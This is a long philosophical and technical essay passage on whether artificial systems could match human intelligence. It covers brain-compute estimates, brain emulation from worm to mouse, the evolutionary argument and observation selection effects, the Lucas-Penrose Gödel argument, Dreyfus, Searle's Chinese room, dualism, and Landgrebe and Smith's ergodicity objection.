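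Two other methods give some reassurance. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computation needed to do what the retina does, about 10⁹ calculations a second, and scaled it up to 10¹⁴ for the brain. His estimate could be wrong if the retina is unlike the rest of the brain. The other method sets a ceiling using Landauer's principle, a result in physics that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for around 10²² erasures a second at most. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at less than 10%. He is not a neuroscientist, and he warns that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low numbers.

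An amount of computing power that is enough to match the brain may be more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by counting those in an old bridge. That many bricks will be enough, but a better design might use fewer. A faithful emulation of the brain could also need more computing power than a system that does the same tasks differently. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom reported an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, where the consensus seemed to be that emulation would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations a second.

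The table converts some of these figures into hardware equivalents, using Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022 that draws 700 watts and does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Real programs run well below that speed.

| Operations a second | Place in Carlsmith's estimates | H100 chips | Power | Operations in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of the plausible range | 0.01 | 7 W | 10²² |
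| 10¹⁵ | More likely than not enough | 1 | 700 W | 10²⁴ |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of the plausible range | 100 | 70 kW | 10²⁶ |
| 10²¹ | Less than 10% chance of needing more | 1,000,000 | 700 MW | 10³⁰ |

The last column treats thirty years as about a billion seconds. On the middle estimate, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of thirty. AI companies already use more than this to train a single model. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, though the largest may have used more. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises on problems.

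A training run can use up to a hundred times as much computation as a brain does in its first thirty years. This proves little by itself, because what matters is the program that the operations carry out. A supercomputer that performs 10²⁴ operations to forecast the weather does not become intelligent. The comparison also ignores the structure that evolution gave the brain before birth. And the uncertainty about how much computation the brain does is much larger than the hundredfold gap. At the high end of the plausible range, a brain would in thirty years use as much as the training run, and at 10²¹ operations a second it would use ten thousand times more.

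Producing a system can also take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A computer powerful enough to run a mind could therefore be far too weak to produce one. To run a mind, it would also need enough memory and fast enough connections to move the data around. Still, the comparison with the brain weakens the objection that matching a brain must take more computing power than people could ever assemble. On the middle estimate, if people can find the right program, one chip has enough computing power to run it.

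### From worm to mouse

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm simulation project, told him that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. A Beijing team published a more complete model in 2024, with a simulated body that wriggles towards food, but it includes only 136 of the neurons.

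Evidence from worms suggests that a map of a brain's wiring may not be enough to simulate it. The map shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly one neuron affects another or whether it excites or inhibits the other neuron. Both properties are hard to measure in an animal a millimetre long.

Fruit flies have given better results. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple simulation in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. When they switched on the simulated neurons that sense sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste in living flies and help start feeding. The model leaves out almost all of the chemistry that the larger estimates include, so some behaviour survives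 drastic simplification. But the behaviours modelled, feeding and grooming, are close to reflexes, and the simulated fly does not learn.

Nobody has mapped all the wiring of a mouse brain. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which contains about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. That is about a five-hundredth of the mouse's brain, and a mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a person. Later that year, American and Japanese researchers used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex of about nine million neurons. They filled in the wiring from data on many animals, so the simulation is not a copy of any particular mouse, and nobody has shown that it can do what a mouse does.

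None of these is an emulation in Chalmers's sense, except perhaps for a few circuits in the fly. He wrote in 2010 that there did not seem to be limits to progress in simulating biological machines. After four decades of work on a worm, it is still believable that such simulation is possible, but "before long" is believable only if it can mean centuries, as he generously allowed. The known obstacles are missing measurements, which better microscopes and recording methods might supply. No known law of nature prevents this.

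### The objection from the cost of the medium

Some philosophers accept that the brain is a machine but doubt that another material could do its work. In 2022 Paul Thagard, a philosopher of cognitive science, argued that "substrate independence", the idea that the same computation can run on neurons, silicon or water pipes, ignores energy. Real information processing takes energy, and the amount depends on the material. An animal could not survive if its brain needed more energy than it could get from food. If living tissue needs far less energy for this work than any other material, then thinking depends on tissue in practice, even if a copy in another material is logically possible.

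This objection is stronger than the mere claim that silicon cannot think, because it includes a mechanism. Physics alone moves a molecule across a synapse, while a digital computer has to calculate where the molecule goes. The brain might use many such processes. In 2002 Thagard suggested counting proteins as well as neurons when estimating the brain's computing power, and Carlsmith lists the result as 10²¹ calculations a second.

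The strength of the objection depends on how much computation human thought requires. At ten US cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 10¹⁵ operations a second costs about seven cents an hour, and renting the chip costs a few dollars an hour. This uses 35 times as much power as a brain. An animal could not survive with a brain that needed so much, but the electricity costs a company very little compared with wages. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, the electricity costs $7 an hour and the chips a few hundred dollars, so a copy would be worth running only for well-paid work until chips improved. At 10²¹, a copy would need 700 megawatts, which would cost $70,000 an hour, and Thagard would be right that cheap copies of human thought are out of reach on present hardware.

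Carlsmith's estimates make the last case unlikely but do not exclude it. Even if it were true, the objection would apply only to copying the brain's processes on digital chips. A program that does the same work by other means would not need to simulate proteins, just as a pocket calculator multiplies without simulating the neurons of someone doing arithmetic. An artificial system need not be digital either. Engineers already make chips whose circuits imitate neurons, and in 2022 a company in Melbourne reported teaching a dish of living neurons to play the video game *Pong*. If tissue turned out to be the only practical medium, people could try to build with it. Such an AI would be much harder to copy than software, so its benefits might spread slowly.

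### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's second argument relies on evolution rather than a map of the brain. Evolution, which has no intelligence or foresight, produced human-level intelligence. People have both, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He adds that evolution must have done this "mechanically and nonmiraculously". An opponent could reply that evolution had supernatural help, relied on a history too complex to repeat, or had an enormous amount of luck.

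In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) closely examine the serious possibility that evolution produced intelligence by luck. They distinguish two versions of the argument from evolution. In one, engineers rerun evolution on a computer. In the other, evolution's success shows only that the problem is not extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. Both versions assume that intelligence was reasonably easy for evolution to find.

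To see whether rerunning evolution is feasible, Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computation needed to simulate all the nervous systems evolution had to work with. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. Giving each one the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly makes 10²⁴ neurons, and another factor of ten covers all other animals. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so simulating their history in one year means running up to a billion times faster than real time. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second, and a detailed one can take 10¹⁰. Shulman and Bostrom arrive at a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second for a year.

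The upper figure is right, since 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ is 10⁴⁴. The lower one looks about a thousand times too small, because even the most abstract models they mention, which need about one operation per neuron per second, give 10³⁴. This slightly affects their comparison with future computers. The fastest supercomputer of the time did 10¹⁶ operations a second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would multiply 10¹⁶ by about 10¹⁵, which would just about reach the published lower bound but fall short of the corrected one by a factor of a thousand. Either way, a full rerun is out of reach for the foreseeable future. Even 10³¹ operations a second for a year is about three trillion times as much computation as a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

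Engineers would not have to repeat everything evolution did. Much of natural selection went into immune systems, parasites and other things that have nothing to do with intelligence, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. It also gets stuck with designs that a person would notice and abandon. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they cannot say whether it would be five, ten or twenty-five. If intelligence evolves only in a realistic environment, however, engineers would also have to simulate that environment, which would take more computation. They doubt that the savings could make this version of the argument work, which leaves the more general argument about how hard the problem is.

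### The luck that survivors cannot see

Suppose that intelligence is so hard to evolve that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces it. Anyone who wonders how hard it is must live on one of those planets. They will see that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, just as they would if it did so almost everywhere. Because of this observation selection effect, our own existence is not straightforward evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve.

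How much evidence it provides depends on an unresolved dispute about probability. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. One of them finds that her room is among the first ten, and the question is how likely she should think it is that the coin landed heads.

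- On the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of the group of people who exist. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails only 1% are. Her room number makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails, so its probability is 100/101.
- The Self-Indication Assumption adds that her existence already favours the outcome with more people in it. Before she looks at the number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. The number then cancels this advantage, and the two are equally likely.

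Under the first assumption, our existence is not evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because all evolved intelligent beings find that evolution produced them. Under the second, it is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, since a universe where it does contains about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. Someone who accepts the second assumption could remain confident that intelligence evolves easily even if the biological evidence favored the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one. The assumption also has the odd consequence that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain of it. Its conclusion about evolution is hard to trust because almost no biological evidence could overturn it, so it is safer to see how the argument fares on the first assumption alone.

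On that assumption, the useful evidence comes from what evolved outside our own ancestry, because our existence did not depend on it. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. The crow lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolution therefore produced fairly clever animals from ancestors with simple nervous systems several times, which is good evidence that this step was not extraordinarily hard.

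Convergent evolution is weaker evidence about how hard the earlier and later steps were. The animals that evolved intelligence separately all inherited neurons from a shared ancestor, and evolving neurons may have taken incredible luck. The ancestor could also have had some obscure gene that made later brains possible, much as animals with very different eyes share light-sensitive proteins and a gene that controls how eyes develop. No second species has reached human-level intelligence, perhaps because humans occupied the niche first or because the last step is very hard. Crow intelligence may also be a dead end, like an old chess program that beats its programmer but cannot learn to do anything else.

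Timing gives some information about the last step. Shulman and Bostrom draw on the physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson, who define a "hard step" as one that would normally take longer than a planet can support life. Hanson compares such steps to a row of locks that people must pick by trial and error within an hour. We hear only about the people who succeed. They open a lock that usually takes ten hours in roughly the same time as one that usually takes a million years, because anyone who was slow at either ran out of time. The hard locks therefore open at fairly even intervals over the hour, with a similar gap left at the end.

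The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so intelligence appeared about 80% of the way through that span. If intelligence requires *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them that early, given that a planet completes them at all, is 0.8ⁿ. This is 21% for seven steps, as Hanson found, and about 0.1% for thirty, so a long series of hard steps is unlikely. Hard steps should also be hundreds of millions of years apart, so more than one is very unlikely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

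But the same reasoning puts no limit on how hard each step was. The successful burglars would report the same times whether one of Hanson's locks usually took a million years to pick or a trillion. Carter used the timing to argue that intelligence is rare. He reasoned that the time evolution usually needs to produce intelligence has no obvious connection with the lifetime of the Sun, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared earlier. He therefore concluded that it is much longer and that Earth was very lucky.

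Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it. The evidence rules out many ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, especially those in which the difficulty lies between the first nervous systems and clever animals. If the design problems for AI also lie mostly there, engineers have some reason for optimism. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the argument also needs the premise that what was feasible for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers, and that this premise requires separate support.

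The selection effect does much less to weaken the claim that AI is possible in principle. Even if the brain took extreme luck to evolve, it still works by physical processes, so the second premise is unaffected. The third premise is more vulnerable, because a design that evolution found only by luck may be hard to find. But engineers today, unlike evolution, have eight billion working brains to study, and these are no harder to copy because the first one was unlikely to evolve.

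## The objection that thinking is not computation

Copying a brain onto a computer, or training a computer to do the same work, would fail if thinking depended on something no computation can do. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used a theorem of mathematical logic to argue that it does. Hubert Dreyfus argued from everyday skill, John Searle from the difference between handling symbols and understanding them, and dualists from the nature of the mind. If correct, these arguments would have very different consequences for transformative AI, and some would have almost none, though people often lump them together.

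### Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument

A formal system consists of starting statements, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof in such a system. A proof is a list in which each statement B is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Checking such a list takes no insight, so a computer can do it. A system is consistent if you can't prove both a statement and its negation in it.

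In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent formal system can do simple arithmetic and a machine can follow its rules, there are true statements that the system cannot prove. He gave every formula and every proof a code number, which let him turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers. For any such system F, he could then write a statement of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, because F can check proofs. F would then have proved both G and its opposite, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G. This is what G states, so G is true.

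F can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that it was consistent, it could prove G. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine that works by fixed rules and states truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system.
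2. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel statement, G, which the machine can never produce as true.
3. A person can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.

An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine would have a new Gödel statement. Even a machine that kept adding Gödel statements forever would have one. Alan Turing had already objected that a person who beats one machine has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas replied that he did not need to, because someone who thinks the mind is a machine must name one machine and stick to it, and he would then find the statement that it cannot prove. He admitted that the statement might be trivial, but this did not matter to him because he wanted to know whether minds and machines are the same, not which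 are better.

The disputed step is the third. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that much itself. To know that G is true, a person must also know that the system is consistent. People can reasonably claim to know this about ordinary arithmetic. But a machine that matched a whole human mind might have rules as complicated as a brain, and nobody could tell by reading them whether they would ever lead to a contradiction.

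Lucas thought he could know that the machine was consistent without reading its rules. If the machine is equivalent to his mind, it is consistent provided that he is, and he argued that people are fallible but not inconsistent. An inconsistent formal system can prove anything, whereas people who notice that they have contradicted themselves withdraw one of the two claims. This is a good reason to think that human reasoning is not hopeless, but people who correct the contradictions they notice may still hold others they haven't noticed. Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from logical principles that seemed obvious to him, and in 1901 he would presumably have vouched for his own consistency. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from those principles.

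### Penrose and the certainty of being right

Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the second book he concluded that mathematicians do not rely on any "knowably sound" algorithm (a sound algorithm yields only truths). In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), Chalmers accepted this but pointed out that mathematicians might still rely on a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound.

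Penrose found that hard to believe, because mathematicians would surely recognise their own axioms and rules as valid. Chalmers replied that a program with a mathematician's abilities might simulate a brain and contain no list of axioms. Logicians can always construct an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but the rules may be as hard to understand as the brain. The steps in a published proof can all be obvious even though nobody understands the brain processes that led the mathematician to accept each one.

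Penrose (1996) replied to his critics that if engineers trained a robot to do mathematics, they would know the training procedure even if the finished program was too complicated to follow, and they could work out a formal system from the procedure. But knowing how a system was produced does not show whether it is sound. An AI company can record every step of a training run and still be unable to guarantee that the model will never assert a false theorem. Penrose thought that only a strange conspiracy could stop engineers from removing every error from the robots' most confident claims, but even if they did remove every error, they would also have to know that they had.

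Chalmers was more impressed by another argument in the same book, one that most critics had missed. A mathematician supposes that a formal system F captures all her reasoning. She is certain that she reasons soundly, so on this supposition F is sound. The larger system F′, which is F plus the statement that she is F, must also be sound, and its Gödel statement must be true. But F′ ought to include everything she can work out on this supposition, and it cannot prove its own Gödel statement. She concludes from this contradiction that she is not F. She doesn't have to inspect F to make the argument, and she can repeat it for any other system.

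Chalmers showed that a similar contradiction arises even if the mathematician is not a computer, using an idea from the logician Martin Löb that Daryl McCullough suggested to him. Suppose that she can do arithmetic, knows what she believes and is certain that her beliefs are consistent. She can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "I do not believe S". If she believed S, she would know that she believed it, but S would also lead her to believe that she did not, so her beliefs would be inconsistent. She can work this out, so she knows that if her beliefs are consistent, she does not believe S, which makes S true. Since she is certain that they are consistent, she comes to believe S, which makes them inconsistent. Chalmers attributes the contradiction to her certainty that her beliefs are consistent.

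Penrose answered by restricting what she can be certain about. She vouches only for statements that a particular computation never stops. Goldbach's conjecture is one of these, because a program that looks for a counterexample will run forever if the conjecture is true. If she is not a computer, S is not a statement of this kind, so she can trust herself without running into the contradiction Chalmers found.

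This restriction may save her from the contradiction, but it does not show that she is not a computer. A computer that was equally certain of its own soundness could follow Penrose's argument line by line and conclude, falsely, that it was not a computer. The argument shows at most that nobody can both be a computer and have this unshakeable certainty. Penrose keeps the certainty and denies that mathematicians are computers, warning that all of science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound. But people can trust mathematics because of its excellent record without claiming that they cannot be wrong. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar point with the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." Everyone except Penrose can believe it without contradiction, but this hardly shows that Penrose lacks an ability that others have. Penrose called Moravec's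 comparison a travesty of his argument.

*Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), an essay on the blog Against Professional Philosophy, defends the argument in Penrose's restricted form. It adds that human errors can be corrected, unlike the limits that Gödel's theorem places on a formal system. But it concedes that the argument "hinges on strong epistemic assumptions about ideal human mathematical insight", and that people who reject those assumptions can reject the conclusion.

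### What AI proofs show

AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis. These proofs do not refute Lucas, who expected machines to outdo people in nearly every respect. A proof that a computer can check in a formal system is one that the system allows. Lucas's argument is about a machine's own Gödel statement, which a consistent machine cannot prove, however clever it becomes.

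The proofs do count against Penrose's broader view. He held that mathematical understanding is not computable, and that careful questioning would eventually expose a computer that lacked it. In 1996 he also wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could produce "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue". Chatbots now produce such dialogue every day. In *Mathematics and AI*, the Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg (2026) calls it undeniable that AI can solve major mathematical problems. Goldberg had not predicted this, and had tried and failed to solve some of the problems that AI can now solve from a single prompt.

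Penrose could reply that the machines borrowed their understanding from people, and Goldberg does think it is key that they have absorbed the whole of past mathematics. Penrose made this argument in 1996 against the idea of a computer with a stored list of correct answers, since whoever wrote the list would need to understand the questions. The argument is weaker for a problem that nobody had solved, because no one could have put the answer on the list. Computation can at least take human understanding further than people had taken it.

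### Machines that are not computers

Even if the brain uses physics that no computer can imitate, engineers might build a machine that uses the same physics. This is the first of Chalmers's two general replies to these objections, and Penrose agrees with it. He told Times Higher Education, in *The ascendancy of man*, that anyone who learned to harness such physics could in principle build a "genuinely intelligent" device. He said the device perhaps wouldn't need to be biological, but he denied that it would work by computing.

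According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if Lucas is right then nobody can build a machine with a person's cognitive abilities. But Lucas, too, conceded that a complicated enough construction of valves and relays might have "a mind of its own". He would then have refused to call it a machine and said that its builders had created a mind, much as parents do, but its effects on the economy would be the same whatever people called it.

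The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that ordinary AI could never lead to a device that goes beyond computation, because a computer cannot create one. Chalmers answered that the theory of computation limits only what a computer can produce from its own resources and digital inputs. If nature contains processes that are not computable, a computer that controlled laboratory equipment might assemble a device that uses them. He also doubted that greater intelligence requires a more powerful kind of computation. If human brains are computers, then mice, apes and Einstein all use the same kind of computation, and nobody has shown that Einstein was near the limit of the intelligence it allows.

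The first reply defends the second premise but somewhat weakens the third. Penrose has no finished theory of the physics he has in mind, so nobody knows how to build a device that uses it, or whether such a device would be cheap or easy to copy. If he were right and transformative work needed this ability, transformative AI might have to wait for a revolution in physics.

### Dreyfus on skill, relevance and the body

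Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI of his day in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), when programmers were trying to write down human knowledge as explicit facts and rules. He drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that most know-how does not consist of facts and rules. A skilled carpenter hardly notices the hammer while the work is going well. She responds directly to the situation without consulting rules, and could not write down rules that would let a beginner do the same.

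Relevance is especially hard to write down. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem. When a robot carries a box into another room, the box's location changes but the colour of the walls does not, and the program has to account for both. If it used a separate rule for each fact that each action leaves unchanged, a program with 100 actions and 1,000 facts could need nearly 100,000 rules. Logicians later found shorter ways to say that most things stay the same, but exceptions remained a problem. "To get somewhere, walk" is bad advice for someone with a broken leg or a destination across an ocean, and nobody can list every such case in advance.

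Dreyfus was largely right about those programs, but much of his criticism does not apply to systems that learn. A neural network on a computer follows exact rules for adding and multiplying numbers, but nobody has given it rules about hammers or walls. Its response to a situation depends on a huge number of learned values at once, which is closer to Dreyfus's account of skill than to the programs he criticised. The arithmetic need not make its behaviour rigid, just as the laws of chemistry do not make a carpenter's behaviour rigid. According to Chalmers, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that works in roughly this way.

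In a 1992 edition, Dreyfus raised a different difficulty for neural networks. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and he doubted that a network would pick out the ones that matter to people unless it had similar needs and a similar body. Networks can now learn much of what matters to people from human writing, at least for work done in words and symbols, but writing helps less with plumbing or nursing. Chalmers replies that if a body and a culture are necessary, engineers can put the AI in a robot among other intelligent beings, or simulate its surroundings, though this would take more resources. If that proved too difficult, people would have to do much of the physical work, as they would for Karnofsky's imagined research AI.

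*Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* tries to update Dreyfus's argument with the case of Gemini, Google's chatbot, which in August 2025 got stuck on some problems and produced messages that looked like despair. The essay argues that Gemini did not know that it did not know, whereas a conscious person could have admitted defeat. The evidence for this claim is poor because it came from asking Gemini. A fault in one chatbot is also little evidence about what every possible program can do.

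### The Chinese room

Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding, however well the program performs. He imagined himself locked in a room with books of rules for manipulating Chinese characters, which he could not read. People pass questions in Chinese through a slot. He matches the shapes, follows the rules and passes back answers that make perfect sense to a native speaker. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he still understands no Chinese.

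A common reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule books and leave the room, and that he would then be the whole system but still not understand Chinese. Intuitions about whether such a system understands are hard to trust, though, because the man would have to memorise so much and take so long to apply it. A large language model may use around 10¹¹ steps of arithmetic for each word, so a person who did one step a second would need about 3,000 years to produce a word.

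Philosophers have not settled whether Searle is right, but the question has little bearing on transformative AI, because he assumes that the room's answers are perfect. If a room answered every question as well as a Chinese engineer does, it could design bridges whether or not it understood anything. Searle also thought that brains are biological machines and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think, so he was not defending an immaterial mind.

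Chalmers's second general reply is to define intelligence by behaviour, because a system's actions would have just as much effect if it lacked consciousness or understanding. In his later reply to critics, he added that intelligence can be defined as understanding instead, because the arguments from brain emulation and evolution are also reasons to think that people could create a system that understands.

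### Whether missing understanding would show

The second reply assumes that a machine could produce the right behaviour without understanding. Ned Block described an extreme case in 1981, a machine that stores a sensible response to every possible conversation and looks up what to say. No one could build it, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Penrose used the same kind of rapid growth in possibilities to argue that a computer could not rely on stored answers for long. A real machine has to work out its responses, and perhaps nothing can do that well enough without understanding.

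Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, argued that existing systems showed the effects of this lack. Self-driving cars had crashed, chatbots had made racist remarks, and credit-scoring programs had discriminated against women. The computer scientist Judea Pearl blamed such errors on systems that fit curves to data without modelling cause and effect. Bishop thought the problem went deeper, because a computer "cannot understand anything at all". As evidence he cited seventy years of almost no progress on machines that can apply knowledge from one field to another.

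Searle's thought experiment doesn't support this prediction, since the man in the room makes no mistakes. Anyone who expects mistakes has to say which ability the machine will lack, so that others can test for it. A machine that passes the test can do the work, whether it understands the task or the task doesn't require understanding. If a machine fails, its errors could come from bad data, too little training or Pearl's missing causes, and people who understand a subject also make plenty of errors. A kind of failure that persisted in every design, however much engineers trained the machines, would be much better evidence for Bishop's view.

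Some critics expect only present designs to fail in this way. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that current neural networks will never truly understand anything, however large. But Bui also outlines what a genuinely intelligent machine would need, so the argument supports building a different kind of machine.

People can also fail to understand what an AI has done. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must give people insight, and that AI's proofs have not done so. Even if they are right about the word "proof", mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true and can build on it. The lack of insight could be a bigger problem in other fields. No program can check a new drug the way a proof checker checks a theorem, so people who cannot follow the AI's reasoning will have to run trials.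 Those trials would delay the benefits, as they do for drugs that human chemists invent without knowing exactly why they work.

### What a non-physical mind would have to do

Most forms of dualism don't rule out transformative AI, even though dualism seems to be the most direct challenge to the premise that intelligence is the working of a physical system. Chalmers separates three questions: what it takes to simulate a person's physical actions, what it takes to produce conscious awareness, and what it takes to explain awareness. For each, someone might answer that computation is enough, that it takes physics beyond computation, or that even physics is not enough. Only the answer to the first question matters for transformative AI. A person can believe that science will never explain consciousness and still expect a computer to do everything a chemist does.

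To block the premise, a non-physical mind would have to meet four conditions:

- It changes what the brain does. If it merely accompanies brain activity, a machine that copied the activity would behave in the same way without it.
- No artificial process can imitate its influence. If the mind affects neurons in regular ways, engineers could copy the regularities without knowing their source.
- No artificial system can acquire such a mind. A dualist who thinks that every human brain somehow comes to have one must explain why a suitable machine could not.
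- The work that would transform the world depends on it.

Nobody has detected the influence on neurons that the first condition requires, though a small one would be easy to miss. The last condition can also be tested, and the dualist René Descartes proposed a test in 1637. He wrote that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to give a sensible answer to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. Chatbots can now do this, so a dualist who wants to rule out transformative AI needs to name a different ability and explain why the world could not be transformed without it.

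## The objection that human intelligence cannot be modelled or learned from data

Someone can reject dualism and still doubt that engineers will ever build an artificial mind. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company in Cologne, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, are strict materialists. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a 2022 book with a second edition in 2025, they argued that nobody can obtain the mathematical model that such a mind would need. Van Rooij and colleagues even accept that thinking is computation, but argue that finding the right program would take an impossible amount of work. Both arguments are objections to the third premise, that people can find and build artificial systems that do the work of human intelligence.

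### A gamble with a misleading average

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate their case and answer common replies. They distinguish "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, from complex systems, which evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings and react differently in different contexts. A pendulum clock is nearly a logic system. People, their societies and their natural surroundings are complex systems. The formal part of the argument concerns the fact that complex systems are not ergodic.

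A process is ergodic if watching one run of it for a long time gives the same average as watching many runs at once. If X(t) is some quantity at time t in such a process, its average over one run, (1/T)∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt, approaches E[X], the average over all possible runs, as T grows. A person who rolls one die a thousand times gets an average of about 3.5, and so do a thousand people who each roll a die once. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of water in an undisturbed bottle, where each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the long run. A process is non-ergodic if the two averages differ, or if the average over a single run never approaches a fixed value. An observer's results then depend on which run she watches.

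They illustrate the difference with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin flip multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, which suggests that wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times her starting wealth, which is a loss of about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

The gap grows quickly. If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150, but a typical player, with fifty wins and fifty losses, has 52 cents left. Only about one player in seven is ahead. A few extremely lucky players account for nearly all of the average, so someone who studied only the average would recommend a game in which most players lose nearly all their money.

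### From changing conditions to "no adequate model"

Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning rests on a similar mistake, on a larger scale. A learning system is trained on examples drawn from a training distribution, meaning a set of possible cases and how likely each one is. Training reduces the system's average error on those examples. With enough examples, and a model that is not too flexible, statisticians can prove that a low error in training implies a low error on new cases. The proof assumes that the new cases come from the same distribution, so a program that learned to price houses during a boom has no such guarantee in a crash.

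The rest of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People and their surroundings are complex systems, so their behaviour is non-ergodic.
2. The situations that a machine meets in use will therefore always differ from those in its training.
3. However well the machine did in training, nothing guarantees that it will do well in use.
4. Nobody can write down equations for a whole human mind either, so there is no way to get an adequate model of human intelligence.
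5. A computer can only carry out algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. So no computer will ever have general intelligence, however fast it is.

Peters's gamble raises a problem for this argument. It is non-ergodic, yet a coin and two numbers describe it completely, and a program could work out both numbers from a few rounds. It could even work out how to profit if players were allowed to stake only part of their wealth. For a player who stakes a quarter each round, a win multiplies her total wealth by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9, so one of each leaves her with 1.0125 times what she had, and she typically gains about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is much simpler than a real complex system. Their conclusion must then depend on the other features of complex systems, and less on the formal definition of ergodicity than it seems to.

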